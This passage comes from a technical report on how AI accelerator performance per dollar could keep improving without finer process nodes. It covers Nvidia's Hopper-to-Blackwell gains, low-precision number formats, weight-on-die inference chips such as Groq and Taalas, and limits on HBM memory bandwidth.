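The Nvidia figures come from software running on real hardware, while Galileo's come from a model of a chip that Davies and Sankaralingam did not build. The model assumes a 2.4 GHz clock, against 1.4 GHz for Nvidia's chips. It also gives the G7 more than four times the V100's peak speed per square millimetre, although both are 12 nm chips.

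The H100 in the comparison is the slower of two main versions. Epoch AI lists the faster one at 990 trillion operations per second, 31% more, though it draws twice the power. If its real speed is also 31% higher, Galileo's lead in inference almost disappears and it falls behind in training. The G7 is also limited by its 16 gigabytes of memory, which would hold at most 8 billion 16-bit weights. A large model would therefore need many chips, but the study covers only single chips.

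Galileo's advantage also shrinks as the gap between nodes widens. A G5 with the H100's full peak speed would have exceeded the reticle limit, so Davies and Sankaralingam used a slower one. They acknowledge that matching raw computing power through design gets harder as transistors become more plentiful. A company could also build Galileo at 5 nm, which would put the 12 nm version behind again.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

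Two generations of Nvidia chips come close to a real-world test of a node freeze. NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100, from the Hopper generation, on a TSMC process called 4N, and the Blackwell generation on 4NP. Both are refined versions of TSMC's 5 nm node. Yet by Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, buys 2.33 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price. The gain breaks down roughly as follows:

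2.3 ≈ 2.0 (silicon area) × 1.3 (density) × 0.97 (16-bit speed per transistor) × 1.5 (extra 4-bit speed) ÷ 1.63 (price).

The largest factor is Blackwell's second die, which software treats as part of the same chip. Transistor density also rose by up to 30%, even though the node stayed in the same class. Some of this increase may come from a different mix of circuits, since memory cells pack more tightly than logic, but a freeze defined only by nanometre class would permit all of it. At 16-bit precision, performance per transistor did not improve.

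Nvidia achieved the factor of 1.5 by favoring 4-bit operations over other kinds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the later Blackwell chips do 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second instead of 10 quadrillion. In exchange, Nvidia cut their speed on 8-bit integers from 4.5 quadrillion operations per second to 0.3 quadrillion, reduced their 64-bit speed and raised their power by 200 watts.

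The price factor comes from Epoch AI's performance figures, which imply that a GB300 costs about $42,000. Buyers get twice the silicon for 1.63 times the price. Nvidia sets that price far above the production cost, so part of the gain reflects its pricing and could have been larger or smaller with the same chip.

The customer's benefit depends on the workload. For 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 offers only about 1.5 times the H100's peak performance per dollar. A customer who can switch from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on the GB300 gets about 4.6 times the peak performance per dollar. Memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters most for decoding, rose by about 40%.

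The 2.33-fold gain took about three years, or about 34% a year. If the H100's higher 2023 price is the baseline, the gain is about 44% a year, close to the 49% trend for all AI chips. This one change of generation produced most of that trend, so performance per dollar grew quickly from 2023 to 2025 with very little help from finer nodes.

### The accelerator wall

Whether such gains could continue for long under a freeze is less clear. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argue that they could not, because specialised chips have depended on transistor growth more than their designers' successes suggest. They define a chip's specialisation return as

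specialisation return = total gain in performance ÷ gain expected from better transistors alone.

To estimate the denominator, they built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 graphics processors. The model predicts a chip's potential from its node, die area, clock speed and power.

Between 2012 and 2016, the speed of dedicated Bitcoin mining chips per square millimetre rose 510-fold as manufacturers moved from 130 nm to 16 nm. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves a specialisation return of only 1.7. Graphics processors ran popular games four to six times as fast after six years, but the return was between 0.95 and 1.44 in the five tests plotted, which cover three games. The fastest video-decoding chips had a return below 1, which means they used their transistors less effectively than the oldest chip did.

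Neural networks did better. On reprogrammable chips made at 28 nm and 20 nm, the speed of AlexNet, an image recognition network, rose about 24-fold, with a specialisation return of up to six. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the return to level off.

They reason that there are only so many ways to arrange a given computation on a given number of transistors. Once engineers have found a nearly optimal arrangement, only more or better transistors can help. Moving to a new kind of chip brings a large one-time gain, as when Bitcoin miners replaced general-purpose processors with dedicated ones. In an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, they wrote that "optimization gains are non-recurring." They projected that neural networks on reprogrammable chips would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster by the end of transistor scaling,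 which they then expected at 5 nm, even with the benefit of the finer nodes still to come.

Nvidia's later chips fit the argument fairly well if the number format is held fixed. Tensor cores raised 16-bit speed per transistor fourfold, and the H100 later doubled it, partly through a clock about 30% faster. The A100 and Blackwell did not improve it.

But the wall applies to a fixed computation, and AI developers have kept changing theirs. The GB300 does 7.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100 does 8-bit operations, with 2.6 times as many transistors. Developers who could accept the lower precision therefore got nearly three times as many operations per transistor, while 16-bit speed per transistor stayed the same. Precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

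Fuchs and Wentzlaff recommended looking beyond the individual die, to package-level integration and new kinds of memory. Blackwell's second die is a step in that direction, but it adds transistors by adding silicon, whereas a finer node fits more transistors into the same area. Whether a larger package also gives more performance per dollar depends on the cost of the extra dies, memory and assembly.

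## Specialised chips and shorter number formats

Adding silicon costs money, so a chipmaker under a node freeze would also want more work from each transistor. Designers have two established ways to get it, which are to build chips that do little except multiply matrices and to shorten the numbers those chips multiply. Mainstream AI chips already have most of the gain from the first method and much of the gain from the second. A few companies have gone further and built chips that only run trained models, in one case a single model.

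### Instruction overhead

Before carrying out an instruction, a general-purpose processor has to fetch it, decode it to find out which circuits to use, and bring the right numbers to those circuits. Dally (2021), in *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators*, gives the energy for these steps as 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whether the instruction then does one multiplication or dozens. His figures are for a 45 nm process, so only the ratios apply to modern chips, and only roughly.

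| Instruction | Energy for the arithmetic | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% |
| Four 16-bit multiply-adds together | 6 pJ | 500% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 pJ | 22% |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 pJ | 16% |

(The percentages for the matrix instructions appear to be shares of the total energy. The other two compare the overhead with the arithmetic alone.)

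Neural network computation consists mostly of multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A multiply-add executed on its own uses 31.5 picojoules, of which 1.5 go to arithmetic and 30 to overhead. A matrix instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers at once, which spreads the overhead over many multiply-adds. It uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, enough for about 70 multiply-adds, so each one uses about 1.9 picojoules including overhead, roughly a sixteenth of what it would use on its own.

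Nvidia's data centre chips have kept the overhead of their general-purpose machinery low since the V100, so a company can't beat a modern graphics processor by much just by leaving that machinery out. Larger savings have to come from moving less data or using simpler arithmetic.

### Systolic arrays

A systolic array passes each number from one multiplier to the next, so the chip doesn't have to fetch it again. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium both work this way, according to Peake in *AI Chip Architectures*. The first TPU had 29 times the inference throughput of a general-purpose processor and 80 times its energy efficiency.

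In a small example, the array has two rows and two columns of cells, each holding one weight. The top row holds 1 and 2, and the bottom row holds 3 and 4. The array multiplies a matrix of inputs, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), by this matrix of weights. The first number of each input row enters the array's top row from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row one step later. At each step, a cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the sum arriving from above, and then passes the input to the right and the new sum down.

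| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The numbers in bold leave the bottom of the array and form the matrix product, with rows (23, 34) and (31, 46). The chip fetched each input once and used it twice. An array 256 cells wide, like the first TPU's, would use each input 256 times.

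Half of the cells' time in the example goes to waste while the array fills and drains. For N rows of inputs and an array n cells wide, the busy share is

N ÷ (N + 2n − 2).

With n = 256, each cell is busy 95% of the time when there are 10,000 rows, but for only one step in 511 when there is a single row. Training and prefill supply thousands of rows at a time, while decode for one user supplies only one. Real chips can avoid some of this idle time by starting the next multiplication early, but they still have to load new weights for it. Systolic arrays therefore help most where arithmetic is already the bottleneck.

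### Why shorter numbers need smaller circuits

A chip multiplies two b-bit numbers as in long multiplication, by multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other and adding up the results. This takes b² one-bit products, so halving the number of bits shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of the size.

Most AI chips use floating-point numbers, which, like scientific notation, have a sign, some significant digits and an exponent. To multiply two of these numbers, the chip multiplies their significant digits and only has to add their exponents. The standard 16-bit format has 11 significant bits, a common 8-bit format has 4, and the usual 4-bit format has 2. The multiplier forms a one-bit product for each pair of significant bits from the two numbers, so these formats need 121, 16 and 4 products respectively.

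Shorter numbers save less energy in the rest of the circuit than in the multiplier. Dally estimates that an 8-bit integer multiplier uses as much energy as 102 one-bit adders, and that the 24-bit adder and register that keep the running total use as much as another 96. A 4-bit multiplier would use about 26. If the running total stayed at 24 bits, the energy of the whole unit would fall from 198 to 122, a factor of 1.6. With 1-bit numbers it would fall to about 98. Designers can save more by adding several products together before they update the total, but the quadratic saving on multipliers matters less as the numbers get shorter.

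Dally proposed eliminating the multiplier by storing the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. By the same estimate, a multiply-add on 6-bit logarithms would use 33 units of energy instead of 198. Adding numbers stored as logarithms normally takes a lot of computation, but his design avoids this by sorting the products into separate counters and converting the results to ordinary numbers at the end. Blackwell chips use 4-bit floating point instead.

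### Four-bit formats and their accuracy

A 4-bit floating-point number can take only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover the range of a model's weights, a chip stores them in small blocks and multiplies each block by a shared scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the chip can use a scale of 0.02, storing that weight as 6 and a weight of 0.04 as 2. If the block also contained a weight of 1.2, the scale would have to be 0.2. Dividing 0.04 by that scale gives 0.2, which rounds to zero.

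With smaller blocks, one large weight reduces the precision of fewer other weights. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 with an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. Dally reported in 2024 that support for shared scales added only 0.8% to the energy use of a 5 nm test chip.

Trained models lose little accuracy at 4-bit precision. When Nvidia converted DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, from 8 to 4 bits in 2025, its scores fell by about one percentage point or less on most tests. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that year with most of their weights already in a 4-bit format.

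Training is harder, because each update changes a weight only slightly and coarse rounding can erase the change. Nvidia researchers nevertheless trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in 2025 with most of the matrix arithmetic in 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits, though it did somewhat worse on coding. The researchers kept the most sensitive layers and the master copy of the weights at higher precision, so training sped up less than the format's peak speed suggests. The largest models of 2026 are also far bigger than this one.

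There is less evidence for formats below 4 bits. In 2025 Microsoft trained a model with 2 billion weights, each limited to −1, 0 or 1, and it roughly matched ordinary models of its size. But its other numbers used 8 bits, and nobody has shown the same result for a leading model. Going from 4 bits to 1 would cut the data moved by a factor of four at most. If every 16 numbers still shared an 8-bit scale, the average size per number would fall from 4.5 bits to 1.5, a factor of three.

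Dally expected a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from a combination of better number formats, more skipping of zeros and less data movement. His slides don't show how he derived the figure or when he expected the gain. His test chip shows one difficulty with such forecasts. It did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, but at the lowest voltage in its range, where the clock runs at about 150 MHz instead of 1,760 MHz. At that speed, a customer would need nearly 12 times as much silicon for the same work. Since electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI chip, the power saved would usually not justify the extra silicon.

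### Inference chips that keep the weights on the die

Decode is slow on a graphics processor mainly because the processor has to read the weights from HBM for every token. Groq, IBM and Taalas avoided this by keeping the weights on the same die as the arithmetic. The speeds below come from The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* for Groq's first chip and the HC1, StorageReview for Groq 3, and IBM for NorthPole. The counts for Groq assume 8-bit weights and no memory set aside for anything else.

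| Chip | Process | Memory on the die | Tokens per second for one user | Size of model | Dies to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | 14 nm | 230 MB | about 600 | 8 billion weights | at least 35 |
| IBM NorthPole | 12 nm | 224 MB | about 360 | 8 billion weights | 96 |
| Taalas HC1 | 6 nm | 8 billion fixed weights, plus SRAM | about 17,000 | 8 billion weights | 1 |
| Groq 3 | 4 nm | 500 MB | about 3,400 | 31 billion weights | at least 62 |

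Groq's chips hold the weights in SRAM, a fast memory made from the same kind of transistors as logic. A single B200 reads its HBM at 8 terabytes per second, so it could produce at most 1,000 tokens per second for one user of a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights. The first Groq system reached 600 tokens per second with 14 nm chips and no HBM, but it needed dozens of dies.

Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and hire most of its key engineers, according to SamMobile (2026), and had the Groq 3 chip in full production by August 2026. Nvidia lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, 19 times the B200's. ServeTheHome points out that because Samsung makes the chip, Nvidia does not have to use any of its scarce TSMC wafers for it.

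More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* presents the new chip's SRAM capacity, only a little over twice that of the first, as unimpressive. Unless the new die is much smaller, going from 14 nm to 4 nm only about doubled the resource that limits this design most, so a node freeze would hold back such chips less than chips limited by arithmetic.

The chips are still limited by their memory capacity. A full rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes, less than one B200. Nvidia therefore sells the rack to work alongside its Rubin graphics processors, and advertises up to 35 times the inference throughput per megawatt for the pair. That figure is a seller's best case, and Rubin uses a finer node than Blackwell. StorageReview also notes that Nvidia's speed in the table came from a private system before release, while its competitors' speeds came from services open to paying customers,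 so the comparison needs caution.

IBM's research chip NorthPole offers the cleanest comparison at a fixed node. It divides its memory among 256 cores, so each core's data are stored next to its arithmetic circuits. In 2023, IBM's Dharmendra Modha and colleagues compared it on image recognition with Nvidia's V100, which is also a 12 nm chip. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule and 5 times as many per second per transistor. Shorter numbers explain part of the gain, since NorthPole does its matrix arithmetic with integers of 8 bits or fewer and the V100's tensor cores use 16-bit numbers. Image recognition also suits NorthPole because the whole network fits on one die.

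Language models don't fit on a single NorthPole card. In late 2025 IBM described a rack of 288 cards that draws about 30 kW and runs three copies of a small, 8-billion-parameter model, with at most 2,048 tokens of text per user. That limit is short for a model of this period.

Taalas's HC1 takes specialisation furthest by fixing a model's weights in the chip's wiring during manufacture. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes an 815-square-millimetre die made on TSMC's 6 nm process, on a card that draws about 200 watts. Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. Ordinary SRAM on the same die holds the KV cache and small adjustments to the model.

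In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims that Taalas's HC1 chip is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas measured the speed itself, and the HC1 runs a somewhat worse version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B because Taalas compressed the weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. The next generation will use standard 4-bit numbers.

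The cost claim depends on how the customer uses the chip. An HC1 die would cost about $235 if 60% of dies work and a wafer costs $9,000, roughly the price for TSMC's closely related 7 nm process. If the board, assembly and testing add $500, the card costs about $735 to make, against $6,400 for a B200. If 17,000 tokens per second is the HC1's total output, the B200 would have to produce about 150,000 tokens per second across all its users to match it per dollar of production cost. That would take a quarter of the B200's peak 4-bit arithmetic, which is probably more than it could sustain, because it has to read each user's KV cache separately. On these rough numbers, the HC1 produces more tokens per dollar, but its advantage is much smaller than its speed for a single user suggests.

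Large models would also need a lot of silicon. At 8 billion weights per die, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights would fill 84 dies, while two B200s can hold them in 4-bit form. Taalas expects its next generation to fit 20 billion weights per die, which would reduce the count to 34. Models like DeepSeek-R1 use only a small part of their weights for each token, so much of the fixed circuitry would be idle at any moment.

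Taalas calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator and planned to offer a leading model on the new generation by the winter of 2026. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, completed its purchase of Taalas in November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors (AMD, 2026).

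### Inference gains and training gains

None of these designs is meant for training large models. Training changes a model's weights, and an HC1's weights are fixed in the chip, so it allows only small adjustments. The SRAM chips have too little memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. An 8-billion-weight model would therefore need 128 gigabytes, all the SRAM in a 256-chip Groq 3 rack, and intermediate results would need more.

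Matrix instructions, systolic arrays and number formats down to about 4 bits serve both purposes. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, for example.

Some inference chips could also help with training, because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempted answers and learns from their scores. Generating the attempts is inference, so a chip like Groq's could do that part and load new weights after each round of updates. An HC1 could not, because its fixed weights would be out of date after the first round.

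### When the models change

The main objection to narrow chips is that AI models change faster than hardware wears out. If a buyer replaced a hardwired chip every year but a graphics processor every four years, the hardwired chip would need four times the performance per dollar of purchase price to break even.

Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, puts a similar objection into a formula. A designer gives a share x of the hardware to specialised circuits, which are R times as efficient as programmable ones on stable work. A share S of the work is still improving as developers add computation and revise their methods, so it has to stay on the programmable part. Compared with fully programmable hardware, the running time is

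T(x) = (1 − S) ÷ (1 + (R − 1)x) + S ÷ (1 − x).

The first term falls as x grows, and the second rises. Specialised circuits reduce the total only if S is less than 1 − 1/R. When 90% of the work is still improving, they must be more than 10 times as efficient to be worth any space. At 95%, they must be more than 20 times as efficient.

Even well above the threshold, the gain can be modest. If R is 20 and half of the work is stable, the best choice is to specialise 14% of the hardware, which makes the whole job only 1.4 times as fast. Lu's formula assumes that the two kinds of work run one after the other. Running them at the same time on separate chips could raise the speedup to 1.9, but it would always stay below 2 because specialisation doesn't speed up the other half of the work.

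Chipmakers seem to agree that most hardware should stay flexible. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects graphics processors to keep most of the market because they can support new models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*). OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only, but SemiAnalysis describes it as a general inference chip that isn't tied to OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured up to 1.9 times the performance per watt of Blackwell systems. The chip's design can't account for all of that gain, because TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places the chip on TSMC's 3 nm process, a full node beyond Blackwell's.

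Taalas's answer is to make replacement quick. A new model requires changes to only two of the chip's metal layers, and the company promises working cards two months after receiving the weights. One of its executives told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising the chips for it. But the old chips still become waste if nobody wants the old model.

### AI-assisted chip design

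Faster design would weaken the objection for less extreme chips too. OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom took Jalapeño from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. Advanced chips usually take 18 to 24 months or longer, according to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from hiring the first team to sending the finished design to the factory, which is still fast but much less unusual. It is unknown how much of the speed is due to AI, because the companies also credit Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between the teams, and they have not disclosed which tasks the models did.

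*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) makes the strongest claims for automation. Sankaralingam, an Nvidia researcher who also co-wrote *Defying Moore*, estimates that a company seriously considers only 50 to 100 distinct designs per chip generation. One missed opportunity was building separate chips for prefill and decode, which could have raised throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times. Designers could have worked out the benefit years earlier from the different demands of the two stages. He argues that language models could generate and test thousands of designs a week and cut the design stage from more than ten months to a few weeks.

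In his main test, a language model received problems from published chip research with the solutions removed. It produced a workable mechanism in 95% of 165 runs, and in about a third of the runs it rediscovered the published solution exactly. However, its training data may have included some of those papers, and the researchers who wrote them had already identified the problems, which is difficult work. Engineers would also still have to verify a chip that used the mechanism, and a factory would need months to make it.

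Under a node freeze, automated design would bring chips for a fixed computation to the accelerator wall sooner, but it would not raise that limit. When developers change the computation, automated design would let chipmakers produce chips for the new one more quickly, so narrowly specialised chips would spend more of their working lives running models that people still want.

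## High-bandwidth memory and memory stacked on logic

Even on a chip well suited to its model, the arithmetic units spend most of decode waiting for data. Faster memory would shorten the wait, and a freeze on logic nodes might not cover memory, because memory makers use their own manufacturing processes.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Together with the chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth, it sets an upper limit called the roofline:

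attainable speed = min(peak speed, bandwidth × intensity).

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit, called the roofline, rises in a straight line until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat. Nvidia's B200 can do 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers and move 8 terabytes per second, so its roofline flattens at about 560 operations per byte. Tasks below that intensity are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

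Decode for a single user is far below that point. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. For every token, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes and does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, an intensity of 2 operations per byte. At 8 terabytes per second, it can generate at most 114 tokens per second. The arithmetic units then run at 0.4% of their peak, so a finer node that doubled the peak would not raise this limit.

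Batching raises the intensity. 281 users would be enough to make decode compute-bound if the chip read only the weights, but it also has to read each user's KV cache. The table is based on a cache of 1 gigabyte per user, enough for a few thousand tokens in a typical model of this size. The B200's 192 gigabytes of memory then hold the weights and about 120 caches.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
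|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 113 | 113 |
| 10 | 80 GB | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 120 GB | 67 | 3,300 |
| 120 | 190 GB | 42 | 5,100 |

With a full batch, the chip produces 45 times as many tokens as it does for a single user, at almost the same cost. Even so, the arithmetic takes less than 4 of the 24 milliseconds in each step. If the caches grew to 4 gigabytes, only 30 users would fit and total output would fall to about 1,300 tokens per second.

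AI developers are moving in that direction. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) list long prompts and "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, among the trends that strain memory. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) write that operators have had to serve reasoning models in smaller batches, which makes each token more expensive.

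### Why memory fell behind

Arithmetic speed has long improved much faster than memory bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Fireside Alpha (2026), in *Hot Chips ‘26*, reports that an engineer from the memory maker Micron told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that computing speed still triples every two years, while HBM bandwidth only doubles.

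The price of memory bandwidth has fallen much more slowly than the price of arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked the fastest Nvidia data centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6%, while launch prices grew by 22.7%. Bandwidth per dollar of launch price therefore rose by only 5.6% a year, against about 37% for 16-bit speed.

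A node freeze would slow the faster of these two trends, which matters little for memory-bound decode.

### How an HBM stack is built

An HBM stack starts as wafers of DRAM. The manufacturer etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to connect each die to the ones above and below it. It then grinds the wafers thin, stacks 8, 12 or 16 of the dies on a base die, and joins them with tiny solder bumps. The base die sends and receives the signals for the whole stack. The finished stack sits on the interposer next to the processor.

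HBM uses a lot of silicon. Its vertical connections take up room that could hold memory cells. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix, a leading HBM maker, fits 0.16 gigabits into a square millimetre of HBM3, compared with 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory. Micron estimates that HBM3E needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5, the current ordinary memory, for the same capacity, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In a package with eight 12-layer stacks, the memory can have more than eight times the silicon area of the processor.

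Taller stacks are also harder to make. If each bonding step succeeds with probability p, a stack of n memory dies works with probability

Y = pⁿ.

At p = 99%, the yield is 92% for 8 dies, 89% for 12 and 85% for 16. Patel and colleagues expect real yields to fall faster, because small misalignments add up as more dies are stacked.

Height also limits how many dies a stack can hold. A stack has to be as tall as the logic die beside it, and factory equipment handles wafers with a standard thickness of 775 micrometres. The industry's standards body raised the limit for HBM from 720 to 775 micrometres to make room for 16 layers, and it can't easily raise it again. With 16 layers, each die and the bumps beneath it have about 45 micrometres. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder, would remove the gaps between dies and let more of them fit. Memory makers have repeatedly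 postponed it, because good yields are hard to reach even with two layers.

### Where each generation's gain came from

A stack's bandwidth is its number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. The table uses Ma and Patterson's maximum figures for each generation.

| Generation | Year | Data connections | Gigabits per second, each | Stack bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory dies | Capacity (GB) |
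|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

HBM gained bandwidth only through faster connections until HBM4, which doubled the number of connections. Adding layers to a stack increases its capacity but not its bandwidth, because all the dies share the same connections to the processor.

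The HBM4 now on sale is faster than the table suggests. In the first quarter of 2026, Micron began volume shipments of a 12-layer, 36-gigabyte stack that moves more than 2.8 terabytes per second, according to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026). That is 2.3 times the bandwidth of Micron's HBM3E. Samsung's version moves up to 3.3 terabytes per second, according to Wccftech's *Samsung Begins HBM4 Memory Mass Production*.

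Nvidia's Rubin chips use this memory, and the company ships more than 1,000 racks of them a month, as 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reports. By Epoch AI's figures, bandwidth per chip rose from 8 terabytes per second on Blackwell to 22 on Rubin. Both chips have eight stacks, so the gain splits into

2.75 ≈ 2 (connections) × 1.4 (speed of each connection).

Rubin could read the 70-billion-weight model 314 times a second, compared with 114 for the B200. Rubin's logic also moved to a 3 nm process, but for a single user the 2.75-fold gain would come entirely from the memory.

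### The price of bandwidth

Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory, by contrast, fell to 54% of its 2022 level by 2025.

*HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) relays a Korean newspaper report that the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack could rise from about $600 to $1,300 in 2027. The table applies both prices to Rubin's eight stacks and compares the totals with Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200.

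| | Cost of memory per chip | Per gigabyte | Per GB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (HBM3E) | $2,900 | $15 | $0.36 |
| Rubin (HBM4) at $600 a stack | $4,800 | $17 | $0.22 |
| Rubin (HBM4) at $1,300 a stack | $10,400 | $36 | $0.47 |

At the lower price, a dollar spent on memory buys about 1.7 times as much bandwidth as it did for the B200, and at the higher price about a quarter less. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) attributes the expected rise to demand for Rubin, the higher production cost of HBM4 and long-term contracts that tie up DRAM capacity. Two of these causes could ease if manufacturers built more factories.

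Bandwidth per dollar has improved more for buyers of whole chips. At Morgan Stanley's estimated price of $55,000, Rubin offers about 0.4 gigabytes per second per dollar, twice as much as Blackwell's B300 at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000. This gain is much larger than the long-run trend of 5.6% a year, but it depends on whether Nvidia absorbs the higher cost of memory or passes it on to buyers.

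*Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia has already cut the stacks planned for its next chip from 12 layers to 8 to save on memory. With the same kind of die, an 8-layer stack uses a third less memory silicon and keeps the full bandwidth, but leaves less room for KV caches. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start volume shipments of 8-layer HBM4 in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

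### The perimeter limit

Because HBM sits beside the processor, its wires have to cross the edge of the logic die, while the arithmetic units fill the die's area. Doubling the side length of a square die gives four times the arithmetic but only twice the edge. In practice, HBM connects along only two of the four edges, because links to other chips occupy the rest.

Engineers call this edge the shoreline. Slides from FMS (2025), a conference on memory and storage, give HBM4's bandwidth as about 1.5 terabits per second per millimetre of shoreline. An 800-square-millimetre die has sides of about 28 millimetres, so two sides could carry 85 terabits, or 10.6 terabytes, per second. Four stacks of HBM4 at the standard speed use 8.2 terabytes per second.

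A finer logic node makes the imbalance worse because it packs more arithmetic behind the same length of die edge. Under a node freeze, the arithmetic in each square millimetre would grow more slowly, and bandwidth at the die's edge could catch up. For example, iTiger's *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates* reports that memory makers doubled the number of connections in HBM4 while the length of edge stayed largely unchanged. The FMS slides also mention a link between dies that carries 20 terabits per second per millimetre, 13 times as much as HBM4. Its maker did not design it specifically for memory, and at that speed it would cause power and heat problems.

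### Memory bonded to the logic

Placing memory directly above or below the logic removes the perimeter limit. The connections then pass through the face of the die, so their number can grow with its area, as its arithmetic capacity does.

The connections can also be much closer together. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives a spacing of 3 micrometres for hybrid bonding, or 110,000 connections per square millimetre. At that density, the 2,048 data connections of an HBM4 stack would fit into a fiftieth of a square millimetre. The paper also reports about ten times the bandwidth of HBM per unit area and 77% to 83% less energy per bit. At the B200's 8 terabytes per second, that energy saving would cut the power for moving data from about 245 watts to about 50.

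If tenfold density gave a chip ten times the bandwidth, a B200 could serve one user of the 70-billion-weight model at up to 1,140 tokens per second. A batch of 120 would speed up by a factor of only 6.4, because reading the data would take 2.4 milliseconds instead of 24, but the arithmetic would still take 3.7 milliseconds. Decode would then be compute-bound, and a node freeze would start to limit it as well. Training and prefill, which are mostly compute-bound already, would gain much less.

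Capacity is harder to provide. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, one layer of memory covering both of the B200's logic dies would hold about 32 gigabytes, so matching the B200's present 192 gigabytes would take six layers.

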